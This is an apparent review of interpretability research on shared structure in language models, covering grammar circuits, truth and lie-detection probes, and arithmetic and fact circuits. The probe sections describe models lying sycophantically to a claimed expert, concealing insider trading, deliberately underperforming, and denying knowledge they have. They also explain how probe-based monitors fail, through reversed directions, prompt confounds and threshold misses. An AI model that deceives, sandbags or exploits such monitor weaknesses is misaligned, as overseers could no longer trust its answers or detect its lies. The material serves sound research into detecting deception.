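*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested exchange on a more abstract part of grammar than agreement, which is a simple property with two values. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it appears earlier. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. The same relation occurs in relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), clefts ("it was the boy that the man liked") and several other constructions. Many linguists think that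 these share an underlying structure.

Boguraev and colleagues used seven such constructions and paired each sentence with one without a filler. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, so the model should predict a full stop. After "I know that the man liked", it should predict an object such as "him".

They then looked for a direction that carries this difference, using a method called distributed alignment search. Suppose b is the model's activation on the sentence without a filler, s is its activation on the sentence with one, and **a** is a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces b with

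b + (s·**a** − b·**a**)**a**

This replaces b's value along **a** with s's value and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If b is (2, 1), s is (5, 7) and **a** is (1, 0), the result is (5, 1). The method adjusts **a** until the swap makes the model predict a full stop, without changing the model.

The score adds up how strongly the model preferred "him" before the swap and how strongly it prefers the full stop afterwards:

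score = log [P("him") / P(".")] before + log [P(".") / P("him")] after

If "him" was six times as likely as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is three times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is log 6 + log 3, or about 2.9. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect.

Training can find a direction that merely produces the desired output, so the important test is whether the direction also works on constructions left out of training. Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction and tested them on the others, and also trained on six and tested on the seventh. One control was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The other used verbs that need an object, such as "liked", and verbs that don't, such as "ran". This second control has the same answers as the main constructions, "him" and a full stop, so it would reveal a direction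 that affects only the answer step.

In Pythia-1.4B, the directions worked significantly better on unseen filler-gap constructions than on either control, at every position tested in single-clause sentences. Results were similar in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that the constructions share a signal for an unfilled gap, and the second control makes it unlikely that a shared answer step explains them.

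Several factors affected how well a direction transferred:

- Transfer was stronger when the fillers were both living things or both objects. This mattered even within one construction, although standard theories give it no role in the structure.
- Constructions with similar grammar transferred better to each other, for example when both used a word like "who" as the filler.
- Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones gave slightly more. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models learn mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones.
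- Directions from single-clause sentences transferred poorly to sentences with a second clause between the filler and the gap. The effect dropped at the first verb and partly recovered by the last.

The frequency pattern rests on only seven constructions and has clear exceptions. Relative clauses are the most common construction but transferred poorly to the others, and topicalization ("the boy, the man liked") is rare but received little transfer from them. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to unusual grammar, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

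A later experiment also did not find the expected effect of frequency. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) applied the method to a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12, and used only questions and topicalization.

| Direction trained on | Score on the same construction | Score on the other | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions (common) | 10.56 | 6.21 | 59% |
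| Topicalization (rare) | 9.79 | 7.82 | 80% |

Transfer was substantial in both directions, but the rare construction transferred better to the common one than the reverse. This difference disappeared in versions of the model with more training. Frequency may matter differently at different stages of learning, or the earlier pattern may depend on which constructions the researchers chose. Desai and Nair also note that punctuation could have influenced their results, and their experiments lacked the control with "liked" and "ran".

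### Combining circuits

If circuits are made of reusable parts, it should be possible to join two of them to get a new ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this in a model of about 58 million parameters they had trained to edit strings of symbols. Its ten operations included copying a string, writing it twice, reversing it and "echo", which copies the string and repeats its last symbol.

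They found each circuit by training a mask over the model's neurons to preserve the model's predictions with few neurons. The copy circuit was the smallest, and most of its neurons were also in the other circuits. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap (which exchanges the first and last symbols) could also copy, but the copy circuit could not do their tasks. This would be expected if copying were a step in the other operations.

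Circuits can also seem to do the same work because their tasks have similar answers. Mondorf and colleagues found that the copy circuit's predictions on the swap task matched the full model's with a score of 0.64 out of 1. But copying and swapping give the same symbols everywhere except at the two ends, and the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers counted only the positions where the answers differ. Overlap in neurons was also misleading, because the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string shared more neurons than most but performed comparatively poorly on each other's tasks.

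To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues kept every neuron that belonged to either one.

| Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Echo | Repeat: fails | Reverse: fails | 78% |
| Shift | Swap: fails | Reverse: fails | 33% |
| Copy | Repeat: 90% | Reverse: 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | Swap: 27% | Reverse: 96% | 45% |

The result for echo is the most interesting, because neither circuit could do the task alone. It makes some sense, since copying a string and then starting to reverse it produces the last symbol twice. But the combined circuit is larger than either part, and the full model can already do echo with over 95% accuracy, so joining the circuits may have just restored enough of the neurons that echo normally uses. Comparing the result with other combinations of the same size would help tell these explanations apart.

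The last two rows show that the parts can also interfere with each other. Adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit cut accuracy on reversing by more than half, although all the reverse circuit's neurons remained. A circuit's behaviour depends on what the researcher removes as well as on what remains, so these circuits can't be joined like independent modules.

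## Testing whether a direction holds across domains

A property can vary along a direction in activation space without being located in any single head or neuron, and comparing circuits would then miss it. Researchers look for such directions by training a probe in one domain and testing it in another. They have done this most often for truth, because a direction that separates true from false statements on every subject could be used as a lie detector.

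### Reading a transfer table

A linear probe gives each statement the score w · h, where h is the model's activation and w is the direction that the probe has learned. To test how far the direction generalises, a researcher trains one probe per domain and runs every probe on new statements from every domain. These numbers are invented:

| Probe trained on | Cities | Negated cities | Sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
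| Cities ("Paris is in France") | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Negated cities ("Paris is not in Spain") | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Sums ("37 + 15 = 52") | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Each entry is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 5, 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

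A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the direction is reversed. The cities probe separates true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but it gives the false ones higher scores. The same probe doesn't usefully separate true sums from false ones. In a monitor, a reversed probe is more dangerous than an uninformative one because it clears lies and flags honest answers.

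The diagonal shows whether a probe can detect the property in the domain it was trained on. If that probe scores only 0.6, a low score in the same domain from a probe trained elsewhere is weak evidence about whether the two domains share a direction.

### One truth direction or several

Some early evidence suggested that the domains share a single direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where the probes were right 97% of the time in two Llama-2 models. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier given only the statements' words and letter sequences was right 49% of the time, so the probes must have used something that the model adds to the text.

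Later work extended the idea to deliberate deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained on simple facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions. The probe scored above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed.

Other studies found failures that seemed to rule out a single direction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reported that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. In the figures Garg collected from Marks and Tegmark, a probe trained on city locations was right on only 37% of the negated versions in the larger model. Azizian and colleagues (2025) found that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other.

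Two studies from 2024 fell between these positions. Bürger and colleagues described one direction for truth and another that reverses when a statement is negated. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but a probe trained on more than 40 datasets generalised well.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model contains some directions that track truth in every domain, some that work in several, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, so its failure in other domains does not show which directions the model contains.

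### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to follow instructions. Their datasets contain about 1,200 statements for each kind of truth except ethics, which has 4,000.

| Dataset | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Definitional truth | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical truth | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
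| Logical truth | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c |
| Fictional truth | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical truth | A description of an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" |
| Sycophantic lies | The model drops its own answer for the one a self-described expert prefers |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The model has to pretend to be dishonest, but states a fact |

They also used three existing tests of deception, in which a model trades on inside information, underperforms on purpose or lies while playing a role.

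Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some of the deception tests. But they scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie. Probes trained on these lies also transferred poorly to the kinds of truth. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so its direction was partly reversed.

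The sycophancy result is more worrying for a lie detector. Ying and colleagues first asked the model a science question to find out what it believed, then asked again with a message such as "I have a PhD in Mathematics … I believe the answer is (D)". They counted it as a lie if the model switched from (A) to (D). The honest comparison used the same question and the same stated background, but the user preferred (A). The two cases differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's reply, so a probe can't separate them by subject or by whether the user claims expertise.

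The model gave way to the expert more often when it was less sure of its first answer, so the expert may have persuaded it, which would make the model mistaken rather than lying. But the probes failed in the same way when Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had been confident, or only cases where its first answer was correct.

Failure on the expectation-inverted lies is harder to interpret because it depends on the definition of a lie. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues count its true statements as lies because they go against that request. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common definition, in which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and by that definition these true statements are honest. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on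 this dataset, and one that tracked whether the model meets the user's expectations would score 1. A score of about 0.55 therefore does not simply mean that the probe is bad at detecting truth.

### How a probe can miss a general direction

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as that dataset's own probe. A small example shows how this can happen even though single-domain probes fail. Suppose activations have only two coordinates:

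| | Domain A | Domain B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True statements | (1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| False statements | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

The first coordinate marks truth in both domains. The second is a stronger cue, but its sign reverses from one domain to the other. A simple probe uses the difference between the average activation on true statements and the average on false ones. Ignoring length, this gives (1, 3) for domain A and (1, −3) for domain B.

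Domain A's probe gives true statements in domain B a score of 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8 and false ones a score of 8, so its AUROC there is 0. Domain B's probe also has an AUROC of 0 on domain A. A probe trained on both domains learns the direction (1, 0), because the conflicting cue cancels out, and it separates true statements from false ones perfectly in both. A general direction can therefore exist even when probes trained on one domain fail to transfer to the other.

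A successful joint probe also doesn't prove that the domains share a signal. Suppose true and false statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in domain A, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in domain B. The direction (1, 1) perfectly separates true from false statements in both domains, but it only combines two unrelated signals. Ying and colleagues count a direction as general if it can be used to read truth in every domain, so (1, 1) would qualify. They acknowledge that the general directions they found may be such combinations.

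Testing the joint probe on a domain it was not trained on would help distinguish the two cases. Al Zami and colleagues ran such a test on six datasets of lies and honest answers, also with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets together averaged 0.850 on the sixth. This favours a partly shared signal, although some of the gain may come from having more training data.

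### Comparing the directions of two probes

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. Ying and colleagues use a version that takes account of how the activations vary, called the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

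This example uses the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) again, but with different test data. The first coordinate now has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

- The ordinary cosine is (1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.8.
- The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (√109 × √109) = 91/109, or about 0.83.

The probes rank most statements alike, even though they look nearly opposite by ordinary cosine similarity. This is because the first coordinate typically changes the score by about 10, and the second by only 3.

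Real activations vary just as unevenly. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct they have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all the variation in these datasets lies along fewer than 100 directions. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine for 56%. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was nearly perfect (0.99). A near-right angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence for separate notions of truth, which undermines one of the arguments against a general direction.

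The value of 0.98 is less surprising if a domain's own probe is almost perfect, because its scores are then nearly the same as the true and false labels. Correlating another probe's scores with them measures how well that probe separates the labels, which is also what AUROC measures. Al Zami and colleagues raise a version of this objection. In their own data, on directions derived from role-play, the Mahalanobis cosine again did better than the ordinary cosine, but by less (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

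The formula also needs a probe trained on the test domain, which requires labelled examples from that domain. Anyone who has those examples could test the transfer directly. The Mahalanobis cosine helps explain why a probe failed, but developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie for which they have no examples yet.

### Removing general directions to find specific ones

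Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations in two stages to show that both general and specific directions exist. They call the procedure Stratified INLP, after an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection.

1. Train a probe on all domains together, and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation h by replacing h with h − (h · v)v.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, which gives several general directions at right angles to each other.
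4. Do the same for groups of domains that still share a direction, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
5. In the second stage, train probes on one domain at a time, using only what is left.

The first general direction classified statements with an accuracy ranging from 85% for logical truth to 100% for insider trading. Each direction from the second stage remained accurate in its own domain but was close to chance in the others.

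The directions fail in other domains partly because the earlier steps had removed whatever transferred. The more important result is that truth was still readable within each domain. But these directions may not all represent truth. An AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the false statements by negating or altering true ones, and a direction that detects some pattern in those alterations would also pass the test. It is also unclear how many directions Ying and colleagues removed before the second stage, since the number is 14 in the main text and 21 or 22 in the figures.

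In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. They erased everything a linear probe could use to predict one kind, then trained new probes for the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind, transferred well to some of the others, and failed completely on the rest. Which transfers failed depended on which kind the researchers had erased. The erasure should have ruined every probe if all kinds of truth shared a single direction, and left the other transfers unchanged if each kind had its own.

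### Chat models and base models

Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which have learned only to predict text. They scored 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations.

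The later training therefore seems to move the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest this could explain why chat models are more sycophantic. That remains a guess, because they did not test whether moving the representations back would make a chat model less sycophantic. The result also depends somewhat on how one trains the probe. In two Qwen models, the gap between the base and chat versions appeared only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly.

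### Reading a direction and steering with it

A direction that reveals whether a statement is true may play no part in how the model chooses its answers. To test this, Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

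log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. The specific directions steered better, but both effects are small. The specific directions mostly made the model more confident when it already preferred the correct answer, and rarely changed its preference.

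The test also favoured some directions, because all the questions were factual and many of the specific directions came from factual statements. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, which is unsurprising because no user in the test expressed an opinion. A fairer comparison would also include questions where a user pushes for the wrong answer.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception (reading) does not always come with success at controlling it (steering). On current evidence, it is reasonable to use a general direction for monitoring without assuming that steering with it will also make a model more honest.

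### Layers, negation and harder questions

Ying and colleagues ran their main tests at one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They found that the answer to the negation dispute depends on the layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it reversed true and false. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement.

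A likely explanation is that the early probes detect whether the city and the country belong together. A matching pair makes a plain statement true but a negated one false, so a probe for matching pairs would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, without representing truth.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation between true and false statements lies along each of the two directions Bürger and colleagues described. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Two teams studying different layers of the same model could therefore disagree about negation even if both reported their results correctly.

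Transfer also depends on the kind of task. Probes could read the truth of simple sums only in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, including negated ones. But transfer was much weaker when the model had to keep count. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on those lists scored 0.82.

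The reason for failure is less clear for the hardest sums. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new ones. The model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the statement, in which case there would be no truth value for a probe to detect. Comparing the probes with the model's own answers would help settle this, but Poulis and colleagues did not do so.

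Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions. For simple statements about cities, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. This comparison uses the ordinary cosine, so it is weak evidence by itself, but transfer from the old prompt to the new one also fell sharply at some layers. But the question helped probes trained on two-operation sums transfer to statements about cities. Their transfer was weak without the question and reached an average of 0.96 with it.

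### When a shared template looks like a general direction

Perfect transfer can be misleading if the lies in every domain come from the same kind of prompt. In *Rift*, a preprint about small models, Nyoma (2026) collected honest answers and lies about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject scored 1.000 on the other two.

But every lie came from a role-play prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the role-play would also have scored 1.000 in all six tests. Nyoma concedes this and says the perfect scores should be interpreted cautiously.

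Nyoma then added a second format for eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model must convince the user of something false. To compare models with different architectures, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other scored 0.873 on average within a model and 0.821 across models. Some signal therefore carries over between formats, but transfer is no longer perfect.

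Even so, the probe may be detecting the request to say something untrue, which both formats contain, rather than the lie itself. Prompt length could also explain the result, since the lie prompts were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the three models persisted, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Nyoma could not tell whether length had produced the original result or the padding had disrupted Phi-3.

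A stricter control is to compare lies and honest answers that use the same words. Al Zami and colleagues did this with a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that it knows them. Almost all the lies in this dataset are denials and most honest answers are not, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model.

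The direction tested is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The second column covers only replies that read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

| Direction | All replies | Identical replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From deceptive and honest characters | 0.912 | 0.721 |
| Upper limit for random directions | 0.926 | 0.733 |
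| From answerable and unanswerable questions | 0.865 | 0.793 |

The upper limit is the value that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. The role-play direction stays within the range of random directions in both columns, even though it looks excellent on the full dataset. Random directions can do so well because denials are worded very differently from other replies, which shifts the activations along many directions.

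The direction in the last row contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It beat the random directions on identical replies, so it may capture whether the model knows the answer. But the lies and the honest denials respond to different questions, and some of the difference could come from the questions themselves.

### What transfer can show about a lie detector

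Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop seeking a universal detector and match probes to the kinds of deception that worry them. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the facts, the layers and the pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The choice of instructions, which determined the kind of dishonesty, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of facts, such as whether they concerned whales or history, explained only 2.5%. A probe's success across topics is therefore poor evidence that it will catch other kinds of lying.

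Their case against a general direction is weaker. On ten deception datasets, a standard probe averaged 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The last figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the test results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the gain from choosing a probe for each dataset is real. But the researchers trained each probe on one pair of instructions rather than on many kinds of deception at once, which is how Ying and colleagues found directions that single-domain probes had missed.

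Developers should therefore train a detector on as many kinds of lying as they can, then test it on kinds it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues also recommend diverse training data, but warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

A high AUROC is not enough for such a detector either, because AUROC measures only how well it ranks answers, and a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. On the dataset of denials, one probe had an AUROC of 0.936, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. The lies generally scored higher than the honest answers in the same dataset, but not high enough to cross a threshold set on other text. Al Zami and colleagues also set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. On each of the four models, all six detectors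 they compared this way caught fewer than half of the lies.

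## Whether shared circuits predict performance in arithmetic and factual recall

If a model uses the same circuit for two forms of a problem, it should tend to solve both or neither. Researchers can test this by writing the same sum in digits, words or code, or by asking for the same fact in several ways. They can then compare how much the circuits overlap with which forms the model answers correctly.

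### Sums in digits and in words

De Varda and colleagues gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores, computed only at the last position of the prompt. The last column gives the correlation, across models, between circuit overlap and accuracy.

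| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

Chance overlap at this cut-off is 0.005, so all three word formats share far more neurons with digits than random sets would. But an overlap of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of the top neurons are the same. Such a small overlap is still compatible with a common mechanism, since Kisako and colleagues' circuit for number words performed symbolic sums as well as the symbolic circuit did.

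In every model, overlap falls from English to Spanish to Italian, and accuracy either falls too or stays the same. But with only three formats, other factors could produce the same order. The models have probably seen much more English than Italian, and *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that arithmetic is more accurate in scripts and formats common in the training data. More training on a format could improve accuracy and increase overlap without one causing the other. Attribution scores may also be noisier when most answers are wrong, which would lower the overlap in the hardest formats.

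Thirteen models are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The rough 95% intervals are 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian. The Italian correlation is not significant, but that doesn't show that the relationship is weaker in Italian than in English.

### Tracing the model's own answers

Attribution patching compares two answers, normally the correct ones, such as 66 for 44 + 22 and 22 for its sign-flipped version, 44 − 22. But a model given these problems in Italian might answer 64 and 20. Using the correct answers would then identify the neurons that make 66 more likely, rather than those that led the model to answer 64.

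De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers, ŷ to the original prompt x and ŷ′ to the sign-flipped prompt x′:

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

Here z is the input, m is the model's preference for its first answer over its second, and M rescales this preference to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the sign-flipped one. If m is 4 on the original prompt and −6 on the sign-flipped one, and patching some neurons raises it from −6 to −1, then M is 0.5, meaning the neurons have restored half of the preference.

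The rescaling makes problems and formats comparable, whether or not the model answers correctly, but the method has to leave out problems where the model gives the same answer to both versions. In some of these, the model probably ignores the plus or minus sign, so the analysis may miss some of the clearest failures.

### Predicting single problems

To predict whether a model solves a problem, de Varda and colleagues added up that problem's attribution scores over the neurons in the digit circuit. This sum, which they call the loading, estimates how much of the model's preference those neurons account for.

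Correct answers had a higher average loading than wrong ones in every combination of model and word format with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.38 is useful but modest, since it accounts for about 14% of the variation.

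The result also held when the researchers patched the real activations instead of using gradients. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, patching the digit circuit restored more of the preference on problems the model had solved. The correlation was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

The model almost always fails when the loading is low, but success is only more likely, and far from certain, when it is high. A model could use the digit circuit and still misread a number word, pass on the wrong number or write the result incorrectly.

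Part of this asymmetry may reflect how often the models fail. In Italian, someone who always predicted failure would be right about 93% of the time for the median model, without looking inside it. De Varda and colleagues built samples for Llama-3.1-8B in which 80% of the answers in each format were correct. The loading still predicted correctness in these samples, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, but they did not report whether a low loading still meant almost certain failure.

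In the same samples, every format's circuit predicted success in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. De Varda and colleagues take this as a sign that all four formats use one arithmetic circuit to different degrees. When they built the digit circuit only from problems the model got wrong, the correlations fell to between −0.05 and 0.11. This suggests that the predictive neurons are involved in successful arithmetic, although this circuit was based on 400 problems instead of 1,600 and so may have been noisier.

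For Llama-3.1-8B, they also compared the loading with simpler predictors. The best of these was answer entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are just before it answers. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each accounts for.

| Format | Loading on the digit circuit | Answer entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
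| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The loading did at least as well as two probes trained on 2,000 problems in digits to predict correctness. It remained significant in a regression with all the predictors, so it adds information that entropy doesn't capture. Entropy is a better starting point for only flagging likely errors, because it needs no circuit and does better in Spanish and Italian. But the loading connects an error to a mechanism.

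### Symbols, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues traced only problems that the model had solved, so they studied what successful calculations have in common. They used three Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and problems whose answers were numbers that fit in a single token. Within each model, a probe could first read the answer reliably at the same layer whether the problem was written in symbols, Python code or words (layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3-8B). They therefore looked for arithmetic neurons in the later layers, again at the last position.

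Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons for each format and measured the overlap between all three sets. The overlap peaked when each set contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then declined. Chance overlap rises with set size, so chance can't explain the peak. They conclude that the formats share a small core of neurons, and that the neurons outside it are more specific to one format. But weaker neurons are harder to rank reliably, which could also produce the decline. Measuring the overlap between neuron sets from two samples of problems in the same format, at each set size, would distinguish the two explanations.

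Naganna and colleagues kept only the shared neurons in the late MLP layers and replaced the others with their average activations. With about 100 to 500 shared neurons kept per layer, performance on addition and subtraction approached that of the full model. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually as more neurons were kept. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

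Attention heads and earlier layers ran normally in these tests, so the results concern only the last stage of the calculation. The model may still use different mechanisms to read word problems and code. Naganna and colleagues cite Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found that the attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of a plain sum were not enough for word problems or code.

The repairs described earlier corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, but 80–85% of failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, while copying from code gave more variable results.

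These repairs don't show where the error began. For addition problems, most labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to the shared neurons describe the result, such as its digits or remainder, not the numbers to be added, so copying these neurons may supply much of the finished answer. The error could have occurred earlier, for instance because one of the numbers never reached these neurons.

How consistently the neurons do the same work depends on the operation. These are the shares of shared neurons in Llama-3-8B with exactly the same labels in all three formats, next to the shares expected if the labels were shuffled among the neurons:

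| Operation | Same labels | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Agreement is well above chance for every operation but exceeds half only for addition. Partial agreement can look better than it is because some labels apply to so many neurons. For multiplication, the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats was 0.76, but shuffling still gave 0.57.

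### One fact in several tasks

Factual recall seems to show the opposite result. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model stores a fact once and uses it in every task, or reaches it through different parameters for each task. The tasks were completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from four, choosing the wrong answer from two, and judging whether a statement is true.

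Their behavioural test follows a model through training. If a fact has a single store, a model that can name France's capital in an open question should also pick it in multiple choice once it has learned to do multiple choice. In symbols, they predict

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other tasks), E(t))

E(f, t) is the first saved version of the model that reliably retrieves fact f in task t. E(f, other tasks) is the first version that retrieves f in any other task, and E(t) is the first that retrieves at least 25% of all facts in task t. If the model first names Paris in another task in version 10 and learns multiple choice by version 15, it should choose Paris in multiple choice by version 15.

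In OLMo-3-7B, 47.9% of 1,031 combinations of fact and task contradicted this prediction, as did 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. But 25% is a low standard for having learned a task. At that point, the model may still fail on three quarters of the facts because it is bad at the task, even if it has a single store of facts.

Some facts may also be stored more weakly than others, and some tasks may need a stronger memory. This would explain why facts that first appeared in open questions or completions usually carried over better than those that first appeared in multiple choice. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

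They also tested whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task. It was not, and the interaction between fact and task accounted for 23% of the variation in the final 7-billion-parameter model. However, a single store can also produce an interaction. For example, a well-known fact might have a probability of 0.98 in an easy task and 0.88 in a hard one, while a weaker fact has 0.73 and 0.27. The gap between the facts' log-probabilities is 0.29 in the easy task and 1.18 in the hard one, so adding a fact term and a task term can't produce both gaps. Yet one number for each fact's strength and one for each task's difficulty can generate all four probabilities, because probabilities level off near 1.

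### Units for one fact in one task

The mechanistic test is more direct. For each fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a list of MLP neurons and attention heads to switch off. The training rewarded masks that met four conditions:

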